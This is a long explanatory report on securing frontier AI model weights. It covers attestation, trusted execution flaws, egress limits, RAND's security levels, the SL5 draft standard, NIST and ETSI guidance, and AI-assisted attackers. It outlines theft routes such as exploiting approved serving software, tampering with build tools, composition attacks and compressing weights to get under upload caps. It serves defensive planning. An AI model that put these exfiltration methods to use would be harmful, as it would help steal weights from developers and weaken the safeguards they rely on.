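The obvious answer is to release the key that decrypts the weights only to machines that pass attestation, with no exceptions for old hardware or busy periods. This could be expensive for a developer with several kinds of accelerator, because the developer couldn't run its most valuable model on some of them. It could still use the older machines for less sensitive models, or for work that doesn't need weights, such as checking accounts and routing requests.

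If the developer needs the capacity of its unprotected machines, it can put those machines in its most closely guarded buildings and limit who can log in to them. Extending confidential computing to other machines in the fleet would not protect them.

### Flaws in approved software

An attestation report can be accurate even when the software it describes has a serious flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many places where such a flaw could be, including the Linux kernel, PyTorch and any program in the TEE that handles outside data. If a developer had approved a version of vLLM with one of the flaws described earlier and run it inside a TEE, the hardware would have correctly reported the approved version, but an attacker who exploited the flaw might have been able to read the weights from inside the TEE.

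A smaller program gives an attacker fewer places to look for flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting with an empty software image and adding only what the model needs. This is difficult for a frontier service because fast serving software depends on large libraries that change often. Anthropic's plan for a small loader, described in the previous section, avoids part of the problem by keeping most of the serving software outside the trusted area.

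Attackers could also target the tools used to build the approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk on Intel SGX software, which found that some build tools were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Someone with access to the network could have replaced the tools with malicious versions, and the resulting program might still have been approved.

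One answer is to require signed workloads. The SL5 draft requires all code that runs near the weights to be tested and cryptographically signed first, and the accelerators block anything else. RAND's recommendations for its two highest levels similarly call for code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed. Signing prevents an intruder from running a new program, but signed code may still contain flaws that the audit missed.

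Attackers can also misuse approved operations. Copying data within memory and sending output to a user are both normal parts of serving a model, but a program that can combine them freely might send out weights instead of an answer. The SL5 draft calls this a "composition attack" and says that current systems have no mechanism to prevent it.

The draft mentions two possible solutions. Ascend-CC's firmware can attest to the order of tasks as well as to each task, so a developer could check that the accelerator ran only an expected sequence. Alternatively, the developer could combine many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that the larger operations cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This second approach requires no new chip, but it may complicate software development, and engineers would have to repeat the verification whenever they changed the approved operations.

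The people who administer the approved software also remain a risk. NVIDIA says that the dedicated-server version of confidential computing, described in the previous section, still requires trusting the developer's own host software and administrators, so a dishonest administrator at the developer could be a greater danger than a technician at the cloud company. NVIDIA's confidential virtual machines isolate the model from privileged software on the host, provided the operator has set up the required controls. A developer more worried about its own staff than about its cloud provider may therefore prefer the virtual machine, even if a dedicated server is simpler to run.

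## Limiting how much data can leave

A dishonest administrator, or an intruder who takes over approved software, can get past most of the defences described so far. An egress limit would still slow them down, because it caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, regardless of who sends it or what it contains.

### Size divided by rate

Model weights are far larger than the text a model writes in a conversation, or even in thousands of them. Someone who has to send the weights out through a capped connection needs at least

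minimum time = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of a 1 TB model whose service sends out 1,000 GB a day. If the cap matches that traffic, an attacker would need about a day to send out the weights, even if nobody noticed the theft.

A real theft would probably take longer, because a thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers' answers, and customers would complain. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post about later work by Rinberg and others, describes the cap as a way to give more time to the people and systems that look for intruders.

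A day isn't much time, though. The main difficulty, as the post explains, is that a developer can't set the cap below the traffic its customers need. The cap probably has to be somewhat above average traffic to leave room for busy hours. A service that produces images or video sends out far more data than one that produces only text, so it needs a higher cap.

RAND suggests much stricter limits for the upper levels of its security scale.

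| Level | What the limit covers | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Authorised staff who run their own code on the weights (one of several options) | Under 1% of the weights' size per year |
| SL4 | All continuous connections out of the protected area, enforced by hardware | For example, 5% of the weights' size per year |
| SL5 | Everything that leaves a completely isolated network, including drives and paper | 50 GB per month |

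The SL5 figure can be looser than the SL4 one because several people have to review and approve each transfer.

For a 1 TB model, 5% is 50 GB a year. The service in the example sends out 365,000 GB a year, which is 7,300 times as much. RAND says more research is needed to set the threshold accurately, but a busy public service could not close a gap this large just by adjusting its cap.

The limits also need a safety margin, because a thief may not need every bit of the weights. RAND advises defenders to assume that the weights' effective size is at most a tenth of their size in memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression weakens margins based on size.

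Caps do little to protect small secrets, such as encryption keys or a model's architecture. The 2026 post mentions customers who add a private adapter, a set of extra weights, to a public model. The adapter is the only secret part, and at perhaps 10 to 200 MB it could leave quickly under most caps. RAND warns that caps may become unworkable if much smaller models become dangerous.

### Anthropic's limits

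Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, along with its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. These limits restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the model weights, and security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, many of them common at other security-conscious companies, and singles out egress limits as more specific to protecting weights.

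Anthropic called these limits "preliminary". It expected them to eventually be low enough that even an attacker who had broken into a large part of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights out before someone noticed. In its longer report that month, Anthropic described the limits as experimental and as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thought might one day be necessary. Neither document gives the permitted rate, so outsiders can't calculate the least time a theft would take.

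To set limits, Anthropic's staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's internal systems, and the company says this has already improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders.

In its February 2026 risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed egress limits first among the notable security controls. It said the limits made large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than the goal it had set in 2025. A cap only restricts the connections it covers, so Anthropic combines it with other measures, such as cloud storage limits. Where appropriate, the company also runs automated tests to check that machines that shouldn't communicate with each other can't.

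It is less clear how the limits apply when a cloud company runs the model. Anthropic's 2025 report lists security controls that outside partners must have, including audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access. The list, which may be incomplete, does not include egress limits. Jason Clinton later said that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, which suggests that partners do use egress limits.

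Even then, the cap would mainly protect against outsiders and the developer's own staff. The cloud company operates the network, so a dishonest manager there might be able to change the cap or have someone carry the disks out of the building.

### The Weight Enclave

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft, caps how much data can leave the "Weight Enclaves" described earlier. These isolated areas hold the systems for training, fine-tuning and serving a model, and for studying its internal workings.

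Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and a developer with several enclaves can't connect them directly over a network. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave, so an intruder who controls the software can't raise the limit. RAND gives cables with limited bandwidth as an example. Any transfer too large for the limit, such as a copy of the weights for another enclave, has to travel on encrypted physical media with suitable safeguards.

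The draft tells developers to base the cap on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, so that a theft would take too long to be feasible, but it doesn't give a figure. This approach assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and the draft says developers need other controls if it isn't. The draft also calls for traffic monitoring and regular tests of whether data can get out. The hardware cap limits the damage if these measures fail.

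This design would be hard to use for a public chatbot because the enclaves are inside a larger network with no outside connections. That network is intended mainly for a company whose most capable models do AI research internally. A developer that adopted the design would presumably have to serve the public with less sensitive models on a separate network.

The single-facility rule causes more trouble for training than for serving. A serving site needs one delivery of weights for each version of the model, and after that it sends out only answers. Training one model across several sites requires them to exchange large updates repeatedly. The draft acknowledges that this may be infeasible under its rules. It gives the speculative example of reinforcement learning in which sites work separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media.

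The draft leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to replace physical media. It already allows such links between other parts of the network if each has at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, but it asks for evidence on whether even several devices in a row would stop the most capable states.

### Exits, roll-outs and traffic between sites

A developer that serves its model from ten buildings has ten boundaries to protect, and each building normally holds at least one full copy of the weights. If the 1,000 GB of daily traffic in the earlier example were spread evenly, each building could have a cap of 100 GB, but together they could still send out 1,000 GB a day. RAND therefore applies its SL4 limit to the total across all connections.

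That total is harder to track when several cloud companies own the sites. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide the isolation that SL4 requires, although a more customised service might.

A cap on outbound data makes it harder to release new versions of a model. The developer has to copy the weights to every site and usually wants to do it quickly, but a link that can send out a terabyte in minutes defeats the purpose of the cap. A serving site has to receive weights but rarely needs to send them anywhere, so it could have a fast inbound connection and a slow outbound one. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt, suggests making some cables physically one-way. The site that distributes the weights would still need a fast outbound connection, so it would need the most protection.

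RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each deliberate copy of the full weights. They should fix the number of copies in advance, and the developer should record the copying. This process is practical when opening a new data centre, but too slow for software that adds replicas whenever demand rises. Automatic scaling is easier to combine with an egress limit if each site already stores a copy, because new replicas can then load the weights without moving them across the boundary.

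The serving design also affects how much legitimate traffic crosses the boundary. In the earlier example of disaggregated serving, the prefill machines sent the decode machines a KV cache of about 2.7 GiB, while a 500-token answer is only a few kilobytes of text. If both groups of machines are inside the boundary, only the answer leaves. Putting them at separate sites would make the outbound traffic for that request several hundred thousand times larger, and the cap would have to allow for it.

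The need to cap outgoing data counts against the earlier idea of dividing a model's layers between two companies' data centres. The sites would have to exchange intermediate results for every token, which takes far more data than the finished text, so the cap protecting each site's half of the model would have to be looser.

### Sending less across the boundary

Developers can also lower the cap by reducing how much data has to leave. The SL5 draft suggests removing the long passages of reasoning that many models write before they answer, so that these never leave the enclave. It also suggests combining results before sending them, and moving systems that need a lot of the model's output into the enclave. Redwood Research points out that prompts don't need to be sent back, since the customer already has them. If a model writes several answers and selects the best, the others can stay inside,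 where the developer can inspect them later.

A company's own researchers might use as much model output as its customers do. Redwood Research proposes giving these researchers servers next to the ones that hold the weights, with a separate cap on how much data leaves the researchers' area. Much of their data would then never need to leave the site.

The remaining text can be compressed by running the same small model on both sides of the boundary, one that the developer would not mind losing. The model predicts each token of the answer, and the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the prediction. A token to which the model gives a probability *p* takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes about one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes about ten.

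In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots. According to the post about their work, a general-purpose small model compressed the text to 18% of its original size. Versions adapted to particular subjects compressed it to 9%, or 10% when software had to choose the version from the prompt alone. A developer with similar traffic could set its cap about ten times lower, making the minimum time for a theft about ten times longer.

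Greenblatt had hoped for much more. The 2024 post considers limiting the total data that leaves over a model's whole life to less than the size of the weights, so that a complete theft over the network would be impossible. By a common rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. If the model later writes as many tokens as it was trained on, and each takes 0.1 bits after compression, its lifetime output would be

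20 tokens × 0.1 bits = 2 bits per weight.

That is less than Kimi K3's roughly 4.5 bits per weight. But 0.1 bits per token was Greenblatt's optimistic case. The 9% in the later tests works out to nearly 1.5 bits per token, since an uncompressed token takes about 16 bits. The lifetime output would then be about 29 bits per weight, several times the size of the model. According to the post, cheaper, heavily used models may also write far more tokens than this calculation assumes.

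Shorter answers would reduce the amount of data that has to leave, if customers accepted them. When the researchers asked a model to rewrite its answers to maths and coding problems as briefly as possible, the compressed text was about 3% of the original size. They also tried having a small model draft an answer and ask a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so that only ten bits had to leave. This closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. According to the post, the method isn't ready for production because it often fails to recover the right answer.

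A developer can also examine the remaining traffic. Rinberg and colleagues found that checking a model's outputs could greatly reduce how much data a thief could take out unnoticed.

### The disagreement among RAND's experts

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed security specialists from government and industry and staff from frontier AI companies. The report describes a "heated debate" among them about limiting the output of systems with access to the weights. Some thought such limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

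RAND does not give the experts' detailed reasons or say how many took each side. They may have disagreed partly because some had different uses in mind. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each have a quota of 1 GB of output a month, which seems manageable for someone who mostly needs test results and charts. The sceptics have a stronger case for a popular chatbot, which sends out far more.

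Anthropic has since kept its limits in place while continuing to sell Claude, which is some evidence that a limit doesn't have to badly disrupt a public service. But a loose limit causes little disruption and provides little protection. Without knowing the permitted rate, outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's limits add to its security.

Greenblatt, who supports compressing and restricting uploads, gave the approach about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could take the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. Greenblatt thought there was about a 60% chance that it would be a useful line of defence without such a strong guarantee. Greenblatt is not a security expert and had not asked specialists to review the post containing these estimates.

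The post also warns that an intruder who controlled the servers could use the model there without moving the weights. An egress limit would not prevent this misuse, but the misuse would probably do less harm than a theft, because the developer could shut the intruder out after discovering the break-in.

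## Security levels and draft standards for AI data centres

An egress limit is one of many security measures, and the number a developer needs depends on who is likely to attack. RAND's 2024 report on model weights sorts attackers into five classes and describes a security level for each. A cross-industry task force has since drafted a standard for the highest level, and standards bodies in the United States and Europe have issued broader guidance. AI models can now do much of an attacker's work, which casts some doubt on RAND's classes.

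### How RAND defined its levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others came from government, the security industry and independent AI research, and two specialised in insider threats. With the experts' help, the researchers listed 38 methods that could contribute to weight theft, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees or breaking in with weapons. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, though not necessarily against AI companies.

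The researchers then defined five classes of attacker. For each class, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation using each method was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. A rating above 1 meant that the method was feasible for that class. RAND put the defence against each method in the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use that method. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones, so defences against them are needed only at SL4 or SL5.

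The ratings are approximate because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and RAND had to judge where the centre of opinion lay. RAND also warned that the ratings might understate the threat from states, whose most advanced operations rarely become public. Estimates of an attack's cost can also mislead, since a state can reuse tools it has already paid for.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures that affect serving |
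|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights only on servers; the developer keeps track of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | A few central storage locations; interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which the top states can mount over 100 times a year | Physical isolation, confidential computing and hardware limits on output |
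| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete isolation, or special devices that run the model but cannot release its weights |

RAND offers these levels as a rough guide for security teams and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme.

### What the levels require of a serving system

At SL2, a developer keeps its weights off laptops and stores the encryption keys in a dedicated key management system. Several copies of the weights may exist on its internal network, but the developer must either prevent unapproved copies or search for them regularly. RAND considers it critical to gather the copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because many stronger controls depend on this. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

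SL3 allows weights to be stored in only a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production. Even authorised staff can't read the weights directly and have to use an interface that makes copying difficult. For a public service, the interface could accept only text and return only tokens or the scores behind them. An interface that returned single weights on request would not qualify, because someone could copy the whole model by making enough requests. RAND also suggests limits on the number of people with more flexible access: 100 who can run their own code with limited output, 50 who can work freely on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies.

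Under RAND's SL4, the weights stay in a "protected setup", which can be anything from one device to a whole data centre. Every connection to the outside goes through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs and accepts little more than requests to the model. Changes to the interface's code must wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

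SL5 offers two ways to store weights. The first is a completely isolated network, which suits training and some research but not a public service, because a public service has to answer outside users. The second, which RAND proposes for production, is a device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that uses secret keys without revealing them. Organisations that issue the internet's security certificates protect their most important keys in a similar way. RAND's device would hold the weights permanently and could run or fine-tune the model, but its hardware would prevent it from releasing the weights.

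RAND knew of no such device in 2024. A large service would need many of them, with fast connections between them, and RAND did not settle how existing devices would pass weights to new ones when demand rose. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The levels also differ in how many independent layers of defence they require: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker had a 10% chance of getting through any one layer. If the layers were fully independent, the chance of getting through all of them would be

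- 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 1% at SL3,
- 0.1<sup>4</sup> = 0.01% at SL4, and
- 0.1<sup>8</sup>, or one in 100 million, at SL5.

Real layers seldom achieve this. An administrator who can switch off three of them reduces an SL4 system to one.

### Where RAND's experts agreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Their views ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker to claiming that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top-priority state operation. The most controversial measures were those that would slow down work or damage a company's culture.

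They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Interfaces that let people use the weights without being able to copy them would make this dispute less important, since each person with access would be a smaller risk.

Opinions varied widely on physical access, suppliers and the recruitment of insiders, but little on ordinary software attacks and stolen passwords. RAND's ratings for the first three threats are therefore especially uncertain. This matters to a developer that rents another company's building, because it takes on those threats by renting.

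Many experts independently stressed the importance of sound basic security infrastructure and of confidential computing as the next big step. They did so before researchers published the cheap attacks on host memory described earlier. A developer that uses today's confidential computing has taken the step they recommended but has not met RAND's SL4 requirement for a TEE that withstands physical attacks.

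### How serving designs fit the levels

Read strictly, the SL3 rule on approving copies, described earlier, would require 100 approvals for a popular service with 100 replicas. The SL4 idea of a protected setup suggests a more practical reading, in which the developer approves a data centre once and can then add replicas inside it without further approval. This allows automatic scaling, but an intruder who gets inside would have access to many copies.

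Splitting a model across chips makes confidential computing harder, because the protected area has to include every chip and the links between them. It would also complicate RAND's proposed SL5 devices. If one device can't hold the whole model, several have to work together on every token, and their connections need as much protection as the devices themselves. NVIDIA's Rubin racks partly address this problem by treating 72 GPUs as one security domain.

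Another SL3 rule is that any code with access to the weights should be simple and use as little outside software as possible. Disaggregated serving conflicts with this rule because its planners, routers and transfer libraries all add code. At SL4, every application needs a thorough security review, and RAND doubted that popular machine learning platforms would pass because they depend on so many other packages. A developer would have to put great effort into securing these platforms or write its own. Copying weights from a running worker is especially hard to reconcile with SL3 because it gives another machine direct read access. A developer could stop copying weights this way and still keep separate prefill and decode groups.

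A shared memory pool makes SL2 easier to meet and SL3 harder. One pooled copy of the weights is easier to track than 16 copies on 16 servers. But if each server can read the whole pool, an interface that restricts access on one server does not stop the other 15 from reading the weights. At SL4, a pool behind a switch would also lack the protection of TSP, the CXL security protocol described earlier.

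Renting is compatible with SL3 if the developer has dedicated machines and a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's government cloud. RAND's rule that no third-party service may have access to the weights is a bigger obstacle to renting. On a plain reading, it excludes Amazon Bedrock, because Amazon says it copies each model into an account that the developer can't enter. At SL4, a rented site needs at least a separate room for the developer's hardware.

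When a model runs on a customer's premises, the customer has to provide the guards and locks. SL3 calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines. A bank or a defence ministry may well have these barriers already, but they offer little protection against the customer's own staff. RAND expects models on customers' premises to need the special SL5 devices too in order to reach SL5.

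### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The task force includes security staff from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5. The institute thinks that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

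Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026, assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The attackers might spend several years and up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations in the United States commonly use. An overlay keeps the existing controls and adds instructions to them. For example, the catalogue's control on network boundaries requires organisations to separate publicly accessible systems from their internal network. The overlay marks this requirement "not applicable", because an SL5 network has no publicly accessible systems.

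The draft covers only internal use on an isolated network, so it doesn't explain how to protect the weights behind a public chatbot.

Some of the draft standard's rules would be very hard to apply to a chatbot service. All incoming data, including prompts, has to wait in a separate staging area until automated checks find no sign of an attack on the models. People then review what the checks have flagged, or a sample of it. A company could do this for a few deliveries of research data a day, but chatbot users expect an answer in seconds. According to the draft, there is also no reliable way to detect such attacks by sophisticated opponents.

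This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, mainly those involving buildings, chips, suppliers and staff vetting. Later versions will add most of the other controls. They will build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, a set of requirements for cloud systems that hold classified information.

Some of the draft's building requirements are far stricter than normal commercial practice. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the draft requires shielded racks for systems that handle the protected models. The shielding has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The building also needs shielding. The draft leaves open whether a less demanding rack specification would be enough.

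### What the draft asks of accelerators

The hardware requirements are meant to keep weights safe even if an attacker controls the server around the accelerator, taps its cables or opens the chip.

| Requirement | Purpose | Gap in current products |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in identity and protected key storage | The chip can prove what it is, and the host can't read its keys | None named in the draft |
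| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | The host can't read the weights, even with full administrator rights | NVIDIA's Blackwell depends on a TEE in the host processor |
| Encryption between accelerators | A tapped cable reveals nothing useful | None named in the draft, but products vary |
| Tamper protection for computing cores and memory | The chip detects a physical attack and may erase its data | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |
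| Checks on all code that runs | Only signed code runs, and approved operations can't combine to leak weights | No current mechanism prevents such combinations |

Before decrypting the weights it receives, the accelerator has to block the host's access to the memory that will hold them. It also has to encrypt any results before the host can read them. Accelerators that work together have to check one another's identity without relying on the host, which is important for a model split across many chips.

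Buyers should require these features in their contracts and test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. The tests would check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A developer that rents its accelerators would depend on the cloud company to negotiate such terms, which favours developers large enough to influence what the cloud company buys.

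The draft standard leaves several questions open. Suitable accelerators may not be available in time, and checks on sequences of operations may not be practical for ordinary work such as inference. The draft doesn't settle whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Private background checks may never be thorough enough, because governments can consult records that companies can't. A company's own security chief would approve its buildings, and the draft leaves open whether this self-certification would give meaningful assurance. An outside customer or regulator would have good reason to doubt it.

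Facilities that serve models might be the best place to start building to Security Level 5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study, argues that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. The paper proposes that the US government fund small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them from scratch. A full-scale facility would cost tens of billions of dollars. The pilots would test equipment and serve government clients, and they could also take in a model whose dangerous abilities were discovered only after training. Serving a few known clients avoids much of the difficulty of serving the public, because the operator can vet every user and keep output low.

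### Broader guidance from NIST and ETSI

NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers a much wider range of data centres than the SL5 draft. They wrote it to lay the groundwork for later guidelines, so its recommendations are general. Apart from the identity checks, confidential computing and hardware root of trust described earlier, they recommend that operators:

- log users' requests and the model's answers, to help detect distillation and other suspicious activity;
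- monitor who uses each model and dataset, and keep a history of versions;
- require a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service;
- design systems that can recover from hardware failures without stopping work; and
- build in security and compliance checks from the beginning.

The human approval step could help control copies of weights, since each new version goes to every serving site. The draft applies it to the release of a model but doesn't discuss whether software may later add replicas on its own. It also doesn't grade its advice by attacker, or give figures for how many copies a developer should keep or how much data may leave. It leaves buildings, staff and the supply chain to separate work. A developer could follow every recommendation and still not know which of RAND's levels it had reached.

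*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) is a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards organisation. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) called it a "systematic security baseline" for platforms that train and run models. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the platform must forbid remote logins to the most powerful administrator accounts and support checks on software at startup. It should also protect models in storage, in transit and in use, isolate customers who share an accelerator, and detect attempts to extract a model through its answers.

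Two of ETSI's measures are relevant to rented machines. Each tenant can have its own encryption keys, and "hardware-bound decryption" ties a model's decryption to particular hardware. The second measure resembles the controlled release of keys in confidential computing and would make a copied file much less useful elsewhere. The specification also provides for a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained, which helps more against tampering than against theft. Help Net Security's account of the specification mentions no attacker classes, limits on outbound data or rules on the number of copies.

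The Foundation for American Innovation, which published *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), had warned in February that common security standards fit AI poorly. It found that several of them, including NIST SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, were not designed for AI training clusters. Traditional standards focus on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, and assume that security equipment can inspect traffic at suitable points inside. In an AI cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators on links that have no such inspection points and are too fast for many monitoring tools.

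This criticism also applies to parts of RAND's framework. RAND includes the measures in SP 800-171 at SL3, and those in FedRAMP High, a US government programme for cloud security, at SL4. A developer that met these standards would have a good foundation, but the links between its accelerators might still be insecure. RAND's own measures partly address this, particularly its hardware limits at the boundary of a protected setup, which don't require anyone to inspect the traffic inside.

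The foundation proposes keeping the proven standards and adding overlays for AI, as the SL5 draft did the following month. Until such overlays exist, it recommends treating management controllers and their network as among the most sensitive systems in the building, because a break-in there can spread across a whole cluster. It also recommends especially strong access controls for checkpoint storage, since a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model.

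The foundation limited its analysis to training in data centres with one owner and one tenant, and noted that inference and other forms of ownership complicate the problem. The SL5 draft leaves out public serving, and NIST and ETSI address it only in general terms. A developer that serves the public from rented machines therefore has to combine requirements from several documents, and RAND's SL3 and SL4 are probably the most useful starting point.

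### Attackers with AI help

RAND's classes combine funding, skill, staff, existing access and infrastructure on a single scale, and each class has all the abilities of the ones below it. This simplification was reasonable when finding new flaws in well-defended software required a large team of rare specialists, but AI has made that kind of skill much easier to obtain.

The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on hacking tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model averaged 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Irregular concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets in its tests.

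Hardened targets may not be safe either. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. A model can reach this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" threshold.

OpenAI says that in its tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's safeguards would not constrain an attacker who had a similarly capable model without them, perhaps because the attacker had stolen its weights.

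Irregular also found that evasion had hardly improved from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it scored 100% on simulated network attacks. A model that can break into a network but is often detected is much less dangerous where someone is watching and can respond quickly. This weakness makes monitoring and egress limits more valuable, because a thief has to stay undetected for as long as it takes to move the weights out.

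AI also makes attacks more cost-effective, as Guo and Tomlinson point out, so an attacker can afford to try more often. RAND's ratings describe a single operation, and RAND warned that many attempts would have a higher combined chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt against a real company cost $200 and had only a 1% chance of working, and that attempts were independent. The chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is

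1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%,

and all 100 would cost $20,000. Real attempts would not be independent, since a company that noticed the first few could close the flaws they used. But attempts that cheap would be within reach of many criminals and even some amateurs, the groups that RAND put in its lower classes.

AI could also weaken layered defences. If it raised an attacker's chance of getting through each layer from 10% to 50%, the chance of getting through all four layers at SL4 would rise from 0.01% to about 6%. Layers that depend on different things, such as a software check and a locked door, should be harder to get through than four software checks that the same model could defeat.

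AI helps much less with other parts of RAND's scale. A model can't enter a guarded building or intercept a delivery of chips by itself, and a small criminal group with an excellent model still lacks a state's spies and legal powers. AI may give moderate help with recruiting insiders, since a model could write convincing messages to employees. A single scale no longer describes such a group well, because the group might match a state in software skills but not in physical reach.

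RAND's levels are still useful if a developer reconsiders which attackers pose each type of threat. Software defences that RAND reserved for SL4 may now be necessary against attackers it placed two or three classes lower, but the physical measures at SL4 and SL5 are still mainly for defending against states. RAND itself told readers to adapt the classes to the threats they expected, and noted that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially.

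Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems first, but Nevo expects them to be slower because they have to evaluate new tools, get approval and protect many systems at once, while an attacker can use a new tool immediately. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the announcement of a flaw and its first known use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. At SL3, RAND allows up to seven days to install a critical security update on production systems, which is now probably too long for serving software that can read the weights.

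## What developers have promised and what laws require

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires developers to reach a particular RAND security level. Most require them to document how they protect their weights and then follow what they wrote. Developers therefore still largely set their own security requirements, and their policies vary in how clearly they identify the attackers the developer expects to stop.

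### Anthropic's two lists

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains how the February revision changed this commitment. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and separately lists what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

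RAND's levels appear only in the industry list. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace the few experts able to design new chemical or biological weapons would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It recommends the same for AI that can automate AI research. In its own list, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons threshold, applied to a wider range of uses. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research projects and thorough logging of AI development. Anthropic has therefore not promised SL4 for either threshold.

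Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a better argument against pausing than against strong security. A competitor's carelessness doesn't make Anthropic's weights any easier to steal, although it makes protecting them less beneficial to society, because a thief could take a similar model from the competitor instead. The one exception Anthropic makes is that if it clearly leads in highly capable AI, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

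Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes more specific security plans, as nonbinding public goals. In the October 2026 version, the company says it hopes to keep meeting its ASL-3 security goal but can't guarantee how effective its security will be against future attackers. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It thinks its models could automate AI research as soon as early 2027, so models with that ability might arrive before the improvements are in place.

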